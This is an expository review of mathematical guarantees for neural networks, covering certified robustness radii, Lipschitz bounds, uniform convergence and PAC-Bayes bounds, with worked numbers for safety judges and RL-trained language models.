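# Global bounds and local certificates for neural networks: when a safety guarantee says something

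## What does a guarantee about a model promise, and when is it vacuous?

A neural network is a function whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, are fitted to examples by a training procedure. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns numbers that people or other software read as a decision. Engineers mostly judge networks by running them on examples and counting the mistakes. A guarantee is stronger because it is a mathematical proof that some statement about the network's behaviour holds, including for inputs nobody has tried.

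Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that they could flip an image classifier's answer with changes too small for a person to see. The altered images are called adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness proofs, that these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary testing tends to miss them. A proof could cover the cases that testing misses. However, the proofs with the widest coverage are often vacuous, meaning true but compatible with any behaviour, while the informative ones tend to cover little.

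### Scores, margins and small changes

A classifier is a network that computes a score for each class an input could belong to and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If "cat" gets 7.1, "dog" gets 4.0 and everything else gets less, the margin is 3.1.

Even a large margin doesn't show how much an attacker must change the pixels, because it is measured in units of score. A guarantee therefore also needs a distance between inputs. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. Most papers use one of two distances. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

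The l-infinity and l2 norms permit quite different attacks. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses, among other limits, a common l-infinity limit of 2/255, which lets every number move by up to two of its 255 steps. If all of them move that far, the l2 distance is about 0.43. But an attacker limited only to an l2 distance of 0.43 could instead change a single number by about 110 steps. A radius therefore means little without the norm and, more generally, the threat model, the set of changes that the analyst assumes an attacker can make.

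A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all pairs of inputs (the global constant) or within some region (a local one). If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Dividing the margin by the constant, up to a small factor, gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Without the constant, the margin is almost no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network around a CIFAR-10 image, where it starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. That distance is equivalent to changing roughly 320 of the image's 3,072 pixel values by one step each. For a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, Brau and colleagues obtain a guaranteed distance of about 0.24.

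### Proofs about a region

That guaranteed distance is a certified radius, the size of a neighbourhood of an input within which someone has proved that the prediction does not change. The proof is a local certificate. Local certificates can concern other properties and regions, but the standard one proves that the network predicts the same class for every x′ within distance ε of x as it does for x.

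A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements, and it can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true every property that is true. Neither property is worth much alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but proves nothing. A program that searches for an adversarial example and answers "true" when the search fails is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, because the search always fails when no such example exists. It is not sound, because the search can also miss an example that does exist.

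Exact verification is NP-complete for common kinds of network, so in practice the worst cases become intractable as networks grow. Many verifiers therefore compute an enclosure that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but is usually larger than necessary. If the whole enclosure is safe, so is the network. Otherwise, the verifier has to return "unknown", because the network may still be safe. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, describes this "don't know" state as a consequence of over-approximation.

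A certificate of this kind guarantees that a prediction is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat can have a certificate that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so that every point has a certificate but none of the certificates is useful. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius.

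### Averages, and what a sample can tell

Other guarantees concern averages. A loss measures how bad one output is; the simplest version is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The population risk is the expected loss on new inputs from a fixed distribution, so with this loss it is the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute it because, as *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) notes, the distribution is unknown. One can instead compute the measured risk, which is the average loss on a sample.

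Any sample may be unrepresentative, so a bound on population risk comes with a confidence level. "With 95% confidence" means that if we repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, the resulting bound would hold at least 95% of the time. People easily misread this as saying that the network behaves well on 95% of inputs.

The population risk of a model h is R(h), and its measured risk is r(h). If h is chosen before anyone looks at the sample, it is enough to show that R(h) is close to r(h) for that one model. But a training procedure picks a model because it did well on the sample. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) defines through the largest value of |R(h) − r(h)| over every model in a class. If that value is small, the two risks are close whichever model training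 picked. The same bound applies to every model in the class, so it has to be large enough for the one with the largest gap.

PAC-Bayes bounds relax this. They too hold for all models at once, but each model gets its own allowance, which grows with its distance from a prior, a probability distribution over models that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. (Strictly, the bounds apply to distributions over models, with a single model as a special case.)

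Two guarantees can thus look alike and differ completely in what stands behind the words "for all":

| Guarantee | Which inputs? | Which models? | Random draw of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | The average over a fixed distribution | Every model in the class, with one shared allowance | Yes: holds for most training samples |
| PAC-Bayes | The average over a fixed distribution | Every model at once, with an allowance that depends on distance from the prior | Yes: holds for most training samples |
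| Global Lipschitz constant | Every pair of inputs | The one trained network | None |
| Local certificate | Every input in a stated region | The one trained network | None, though methods that use random noise carry a small chance of error |
| Held-out test | The average over a fixed distribution | One model, independent of the test examples | Yes: holds for most test samples |

The term "global guarantee" is ambiguous. It can mean a guarantee that covers all inputs, as with a Lipschitz constant, or one that covers all models in a class, as with uniform convergence. A guarantee about all models may still be compatible with any behaviour on a particular input.

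### The held-out test as a baseline

The last row of the table is the cheapest guarantee and the one to beat. Set aside n examples that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and count the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, puts the chance that the measured risk falls short of the population risk by t or more at no more than exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure chance δ and solving for t yields the bound that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use for comparison with their own. With probability at least 1 − δ,

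R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 fresh examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. A classifier that gets 3% of the examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. The allowance doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has or how it was trained.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) describes the binomial tail bound, which uses the exact distribution of the number of mistakes and would lower the 4.2% to about 3.3%. This is the sharpest form of the test bound, and in the paper's experiments on small synthetic problems it also beat every PAC-Bayes bound tried. The case for PAC-Bayes therefore cannot rest on tighter numbers alone. Its other advantages are that it does not require holding back scarce data, and that a bound that depends on the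 model may help explain why the model generalises, which the test bound does not.

The formula requires fresh test examples, meaning ones that played no part in choosing the model. If a team tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best one, that model is not independent of the test examples, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

Even a properly run test can't rule out rare failures. After 10,000 trials without a mistake, the true rate could still be about 300 mistakes per million uses, at 95% confidence. Average error on a test also doesn't measure safety against attackers, who look for the worst input they can reach rather than drawing inputs from the test distribution. A model with an average error of 1% can still have an adversarial example close to every image in the test set. The distribution itself may also change. Lamb and colleagues study "judges", language models that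 label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. A judge's guarantee, including one from their own PAC-Bayes bounds, no longer applies if the supervised model is replaced by a new version, the system prompt changes or users ask a different mix of questions.

### When a guarantee is vacuous

An upper bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, because no error rate exceeds 1. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a promise that a network will misclassify new handwritten digits with a probability below 500%.

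The test bound shows how easily careful mathematics can produce such a figure. Suppose we want the bound to hold for K models at once. It is enough to give each one a failure chance of δ/K, which makes the allowance √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). For a thousand candidate models and 10,000 examples, this is 0.022, modestly more than the 0.012 for a single model. Now let the class contain every setting of a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each. Then ln K is about 22 million and the allowance is about 33, or 3,300%. The theorem is still correct, but the bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

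Taking a worst case over inputs can also make a bound vacuous. Some error bounds divide the input space into regions and use the largest change in loss within any region that contains a training example. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that one wrong prediction can raise this quantity to 1, the value the worst possible model would get, even if the model is otherwise excellent.

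A certified radius on 8-bit images is vacuous if it is smaller than one pixel step, 1/255. Any two different images are at least that far apart in either norm, so a smaller radius contains only the original image, and the certificate proves only that the network gives the same answer to the same picture. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a known Lipschitz constant but no training for large margins can produce certificates that are "correct but close to zero". Above 1/255, the number of images covered grows very fast. At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five values, which makes around 10^2147 images, far more than anyone could test. A certificate at this radius is therefore substantial, although it covers a very small region in which all the images look the same to a person.

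Some methods instead give lower and upper limits on a probability, such as the chance of a harmful output. An interval of [0, 1] is vacuous because every probability lies in it.

These thresholds are minimal. Deciding between two classes by coin toss gives an error rate of 0.5, so an error bound of 0.9 for a two-way classifier passes the formal test but rules out very little.

A vacuous guarantee is true but useless. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022), for example, describes an error bound of 2 as "useless but valid". A false guarantee excludes something that can happen. Dividing a margin by too small an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, for instance, gives a radius that can contain adversarial examples. This is worse than a vacuous guarantee, because a reader can tell from the number alone that a bound of 2 is vacuous, but not that the radius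 is too large.

A vacuous bound does not count against the model either. Lamb and colleagues adapted safety judges to BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled examples. With a standard method of adaptation, the judges erred on about 14% of test examples, and the bound was 1.000, which is vacuous. With a much more compressed method, they erred on 16% to 21%, and the bounds were between 0.169 and 0.226. The bound measured what the analysts could prove from a model's fit and the length of its description, and on this data the more accurate judges had the worse bound.

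A bound can also be loose and still useful. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) counts any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but counts a bound as tight only if it is very close to the error rate it estimates. On Egida, a smaller collection with only 792 examples for certification, Lamb and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.394 for a judge whose error on test data was 0.204. The bound is nearly twice the measured error and too loose to show that the judge is wrong less than a third of the time, but it does rule out a judge that guesses.

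## Why do uniform convergence bounds say so little about deep networks?

The bound of 3,300% for a million-parameter network came from counting every possible setting of its parameters. That count overstates the size of the class, because many settings produce the same classifier. Learning theory has finer ways to measure the size of a class, but they still give vacuous bounds for deep networks. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether the problem is the particular bounds or uniform convergence itself.

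### Measuring the size of a class

The VC dimension of a class of two-way classifiers is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines drawn in a plane, for instance, can separate three points in a triangle however we label them, but they fail on some labelling of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A standard theorem, which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) cite in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

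|R(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( C (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a fixed constant. When d is much larger than the number of examples n, the right-hand side is above 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter give a bound of this type for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The bound is proportional to depth × width / √n. Their main test network has five layers of 1,024 units, and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Leaving out the constants, the bound is 5,120/√60,000, or about 21. Reducing it to 1 would take 26 million images, and to 5%, about 10 billion.

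Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the data at hand. Toss a coin for each example, write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and look for the model whose losses ℓ best match the tosses:

Rad = average over samples and tosses of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ) ].

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reviews the textbook result that the largest value of R(h) − r(h) in the class is, on average, at most 2 Rad. If the class can fit any labels, then for any tosses it contains a model that is wrong on exactly the examples whose toss came up heads. For that model, the sum equals the number of heads, about n/2, so Rad is 1/2 and the bound is 1.

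Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that typical networks, trained with the usual method, are flexible enough to easily memorise a random dataset as large as the real one they were designed for (recounted in Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*). The same networks generalise well when trained on real data. A bound for the whole class has the same value in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

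### Bounds that grow with the data

Researchers responded with bounds that cover only the models training is likely to reach. For linear models whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of typical length X, the Rademacher complexity is at most BX/√n, regardless of the number of parameters. Similar bounds for deep networks typically depend on how far the weights have moved from their random starting values and on the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector.

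Nagarajan and Kolter checked how such bounds change as the training set size n grows. They trained the five-layer network on MNIST, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth outweighed the √n in the denominator of the bounds, so the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With sixteen times as much data, test error falls by about 70% while the bounds become more than six times as large. The bounds are therefore too large and also change in the opposite direction to the error.

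The effect does not always occur. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better when training used larger batches. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports that most of the 24 measures it examines correctly predict the effect of changing the training-set size, although each has at least one setting in which it always predicts the wrong direction of change.

### A good model and the wrong dataset

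The class of models with modest weights may be too large, so Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class that would still give a guarantee. They excluded a fraction δ of all possible training sets and kept only the models that the training procedure produces from the others. The bound is the largest |R(h) − r(h)| over any of these models, with r(h) measured on any of the remaining training sets. Removing more models would leave some of those training sets without a guarantee, so no uniform convergence bound for this procedure can be tighter.

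They then built a linear example in which even this bound fails. Each input has a short part x₁ that carries the label and a long part x₂ that is noise. The short part equals 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The long part consists of D random Gaussian numbers whose squares add up to about 32, with D far larger than n. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. Its final weights on the short part are w₁ = 2nu. Its final weights on the long part, w₂, are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

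The prediction is the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and the first term is always 4y. On a new input, the second term is small because fresh noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise. The second term's typical size is about 0.3 when D is 10,000 times n, so the prediction is correct. On a training input, the stored noise includes that input's own noise vector, which adds about 32y. The total is then about 36y, and the prediction is again correct. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set but keep the labels, the second term becomes about −32y, the total is about −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

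Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. We can't exclude it as one of the unlucky samples that the confidence level allows for, because uniform convergence requires excluding the same samples for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversals. Some model in the class therefore has a population risk of at most a tiny ε but a measured risk of 1 on one of the remaining datasets. The gap is at least 1 − ε, so the bound is almost vacuous.

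This is why restricting attention to the models that gradient descent finds doesn't help. All of them have a test error of at most ε, so there are no bad models to remove. The bound fails because it pairs a good model with a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The example also has the same problem with norms. The length of the weight vector grows as √n, so the norm-based bound BX/√n doesn't improve with more data.

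Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each point came from. They trained it on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To make the bad dataset, they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were 60,000 of them. Its boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere, but near each training point it bulged past the nearest point on the other sphere. Random test points rarely fall into these bulges. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations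 that depend on the training set.

### How much the argument excludes

The linear theorem is proved for an artificial distribution, and the spheres are an artificial task too, so neither shows that uniform convergence must fail for a network trained on photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

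A more serious limitation is the absolute value in |R(h) − r(h)|. A guarantee only needs to show that the population risk isn't much higher than the measured risk. The model that breaks the bound instead has a low population risk and a high measured one, which Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) call "not a particularly concerning failure mode" in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. A one-sided bound removes the counterexample, because every model in the smallest class has R(h) ≤ ε and so R(h) − r(h) can't exceed ε. But this argument is close to circular, because it assumes the low test error that the bound was supposed to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques in effect bound both sides, and they prove that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

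Zhou and colleagues found that a modified form of uniform convergence does succeed in one case, linear regression with a huge number of irrelevant features. Of the models that fit the noisy training data exactly, the one with the smallest weights approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows. Yet if the class contains every model with weights no larger than that one's, the two-sided gap grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided gap to do so as well, and Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved it. The bound becomes informative only if the class is also restricted to models that fit the training data exactly. Both restrictions are needed, because a perfect fit alone doesn't guarantee generalisation in this setting either.

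Negrea and colleagues defend uniform convergence in another way. They concede that the trained model may belong to no class with a tight two-sided bound, and apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a similar model that depends less on the details of the training data. The gap between population and measured risk for the original model h then splits exactly into three averages, with Q as the surrogate:

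[R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. One of their examples uses strings of bits, labelled by whether zeros or ones are in the majority. The classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training strings, so those opposites form a bad dataset much like the reversed noise. The surrogate replaces the first few bits of each training string with random bits. This leaves the average population risk unchanged, but makes the surrogate unlikely to be wrong on any particular opposite. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, replacing 20 bits is enough to give an error bound of about 1.4%. This is far above the true error rate, which is at most 1,000/2^100, but it is also far from vacuous.

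So the 2019 result doesn't make uniform convergence useless, even in settings built to defeat it. But Negrea and colleagues could write down a suitable surrogate in their bit-string and linear regression examples because they knew how the data were generated. For a deep network trained on real images, someone would first have to find a surrogate and then control the other two terms.

### Can any bound be tight?

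*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares over 40 complexity measures across more than 10,000 trained convolutional networks. None of the bounds it examines is uniformly tight, meaning close to the population risk for every training procedure and every distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) asks whether any bound can be uniformly tight, whatever technique is used to prove it.

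If the VC dimension d is at least twice the number of training examples, no bound computed only from the training set, the trained model and the class can estimate the error accurately in every case. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, the labels are chosen at random, and at most half of the inputs are used for training. One training procedure ignores the data and always returns the same model, which happens to label all d inputs correctly. Another returns a random model that fits the training examples but is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, which is about a quarter or more of all d inputs. The training set and the model don't reveal which procedure was used, so any such bound must give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate is off by about 1/8 or more in at least one of them.

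This example no longer works if the formula may also use a full description of the training procedure. Gastpar and colleagues prove instead that if a procedure learns certain tasks well, no bound for it can be tight on every task. In a family of algebraic tasks with 11 labels, no formula can estimate the error to within about 0.45 in more than 60% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Uniform tightness is a demanding requirement because it covers even photographs with arbitrary labels, for which nobody needs a tight bound. The theorems don't show that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset, and they don't apply to a held-out test, which uses fresh examples. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider uniform tightness unimportant, and that it is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover. They conclude that a bound for such flexible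 classes should state which distributions or training procedures it is meant for.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has followed that advice and looked at the training procedure. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a tight bound exists for any procedure that is sufficiently stable on the relevant distributions, which roughly means that removing several training examples hardly changes the loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski had already proposed stability as the explanation for the random-label experiments. In their account, real examples share patterns and push the weights in similar directions, so no single example matters much. Random examples share no such patterns, so the network has to fit them one by one. They acknowledge that, on this explanation, no guarantee of stability can hold for every dataset.

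Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat the classical bounds as vacuous at practical scale and analyse the course of training instead. They prove that error remaining in output directions where training made no progress does not affect predictions for test inputs. Nagarajan (2021) also sets the bounds aside in the last part of the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, and estimates test error from unlabelled data.

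Ebtekar and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks don't overfit "remains unclear after much investigation". They cite some encouraging results, including the PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2017, which was below 1 for a network with many more parameters than training examples. But they also point out that a tight bound could show that a network's test error is close to its training error, but not why such a small class contains a model that fits real data at all. Adding the same arbitrary function to every model in a class doesn't change the class's Rademacher complexity, so the bound depends on how large the class is and not on which functions it contains.

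## When do PAC-Bayes bounds become informative?

A bound that counts every setting of a network's parameters gives each setting an equal share of the permitted failure chance δ. A PAC-Bayes bound gives some settings larger shares than others, and it is informative when training ends at a setting with a large share.

### Unequal shares

The prior, which the analyst fixes in advance, gives each model h a probability P(h), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each model then gets a failure chance of δ × P(h) instead of δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

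R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

We can compute the error r(h) on the training examples and choose h by any method after looking at them. A poor prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds as long as the prior doesn't depend on the sample.

The general version covers a random choice of model. The posterior Q is a distribution over models that the analyst chooses after seeing the data. Its KL divergence from the prior, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q favours models that P made unlikely. For losses between 0 and 1, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the classical bound as

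average R(h) ≤ average r(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is almost the same as the first formula. The unit of KL divergence here is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Prompts are a convenient example because language models already assign probabilities to text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to label online comments as hate speech or not. Each possible prompt counts as a model, and its prior probability is the probability a language model gives it after a one-line description of the task. For "Is this hate speech?", the negative log of that probability is only 17.4 nats. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the bound on this prompt's error was 0.468,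 barely below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, and its test error was 0.112. For a long prompt optimised for accuracy alone, the negative log probability was 83.3 nats, and the bound would have been 0.95 with the same number of examples.

### From noisy weights to short descriptions

A Gaussian prior over a network's weights is continuous, so it gives any single setting of the weights zero probability, and the KL divergence of one exact network from the prior is infinite. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy instead bounded the error of a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution Q. They chose Q by optimisation and obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025).

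A PAC-Bayes bound can be small only if most of the network's weights tolerate noise without raising the training error. A weight adds nothing to the KL divergence between posterior and prior if its posterior has the same centre and spread as its prior. If the network needs a spread a thousand times smaller, the weight adds about 6.4 nats, even if its centre hasn't moved. A million such weights add 6.4 million nats, which is far too much for a small bound on any ordinary dataset.

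The KL divergence also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights represents the network. In a ReLU network, you can multiply the weights entering a unit by a positive factor and divide the weights leaving it by the same factor without changing the outputs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that such rescaling can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. On small image classifiers, searching for the best scaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter of its original value. The bounds fell by about half, and some that had been vacuous dropped below 1.

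Compressing the model removes the need for noise. If a model is stored as a string of n bits, we can give it a prior probability of 2^(−n), so shorter strings get higher probability. No string may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability at or below 1. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then n ln 2, or about 0.69n.

Lotfi and colleagues published tight bounds of this kind in 2022 and extended them to language models in 2024. To shorten the description of a language model, they used LoRA, a common method of adapting models that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter. They also restricted the adapter to a random subspace, which leaves fewer numbers to store, and rounded those numbers to a few values. The bounds covered how well the compressed models predict the next token. Than and Phan object that such compression sometimes produces a low-quality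 model, and that a bound for the compressed model gives little information about the original.

### What a bit costs

For an adapted model, the description only needs to include the changes from the base model. The base model's billions of parameters add nothing to the description's length if they don't depend on the examples used for the bound.

Suppose an adapter fits in 80 bits. A decoder also needs the length of the description, which adds 11 bits in the code that Lamb and colleagues use. The total is 91 bits, or about 63 nats. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is √((63 + ln 20) / 20,000), or about 0.06, so a measured error of 3% gives a bound of about 9%. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper form of the bound, which uses the fact that small error rates fluctuate less, and it would give about 5.5%.

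An adapter of one million 16-bit numbers takes 16 million bits, or about 11 million nats. With the same 10,000 examples, the allowance is about 23.5, or 2,350%. Reducing it to 0.06 would take about 1.5 billion examples. The allowance depends on the number of bits per example. For an allowance of 0.1 with 10,000 examples, the whole adapter must fit in fewer than 300 bits.

### Safety judges

The 80-bit adapter comes from an experiment by Lamb and colleagues, who adapted five safety judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to each of four labelled datasets. They trained the adapters in the usual way, rounded the adapters' weights to 2 or 4 bits each and compressed the result. They then computed the bound from the length of the compressed file and the error on the training examples.

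The paper's most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, trains between one and four numbers per layer, which control fixed random changes to the layer's weights. For a judge with 32 layers, storing one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. The usual way of rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which would add 512 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

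The ranges below cover the five judges. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Examples for the bound | Test error with ordinary LoRA | Test error with LoRA-GT | Bound with LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
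| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Every bound for ordinary LoRA was vacuous. On BeaverTails, those adapters took 0.8 to 28 million bits to encode, too many for an informative bound even with 300,000 examples. Yet ordinary LoRA had the lower test error in all 20 combinations of judge and dataset.

The best rounding precision depends on the amount of data. On the two small datasets, 2 bits per number gave better bounds on average than 4. On the two large ones, 4 bits did better because the extra mistakes from coarser rounding outweighed the benefit of saving bits.

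Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label (0 or 1). This score matters if a developer wants to block answers above some probability of harm. The bounds were between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. A judge that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the Egida bounds, although below 1, don't show that the judge does better than that.

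### Models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) computes bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The bounds are lower limits because they apply to accuracy rather than error.

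One difficulty is that the model's answers are random, and their distribution changes with the adapter. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model by adding a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each candidate token's score and picking the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly its usual probability. The answer is now a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the adapter, so the ordinary argument applies. Averaging over 64 answers per problem keeps the error from the random numbers small.

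The other difficulty is keeping the model's description short. Training a very small adapter directly by reinforcement learning worked poorly, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with a large adapter. They then trained a "student", with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers that the student itself had written. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The length that enters the bound is that of the student's final description, between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, regardless of how much computation or how large a model was used to find it.

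The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Each student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. These bounds depend on very large datasets. The mathematics student took 7,726 bits to describe, and its bound used 456,285 problems. With 10,000 problems, the allowance would have exceeded 0.5.

For database queries, training gave a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed answer. The base model's average reward was 0.04. The student averaged 0.64, and the bound guaranteed at least 0.56. Some of that improvement may come from learning the required format rather than from better reasoning.

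The guarantees for judges and for Qwen3.5-4B also require that the base model was not trained on the examples used for the bound, which outsiders can't easily check. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap for their judges. Zhu and colleagues used datasets that were public before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026.

### Networks left as they are

The bounds for judges and for reinforcement learning cover compressed models, so Zhu and colleagues' teachers, for example, have no guarantee. Two recent papers try to prove bounds for unmodified trained networks.

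Than and Phan divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training images in each. They bound the test error by adding an amount computed from these counts to the training error. For 30 classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, the bounds were between 40% and 56% with randomly chosen regions. Using separate validation images to choose the regions lowered the best bound to 30%. The networks have up to 645 million parameters, and their test errors were between 12% and 30%.

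However, the amount added to the training error doesn't depend on the network. With random regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. A lookup table could store the label of every training image and give a wrong label to any other image. Its training error would be zero, so its bound would be 36.65%, but its true error would be practically 100%. This is a counterexample to Than and Phan's theorem, which they state for models that may depend on the training data, with no restriction on the model or the training method. The proof seems to go wrong where it treats the trained model as fixed while averaging over possible training sets. The ImageNet figures are all above the measured test errors, but they are not proven bounds.

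Bazinet and colleagues take a sounder approach by training a second, simpler network, the surrogate, for which a good bound exists. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, and measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with a test error of 5.8%, a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35%. For an MNIST classifier with a test error of 0.5%, the bound was 3.5%. Both bounds hold with 99% confidence.

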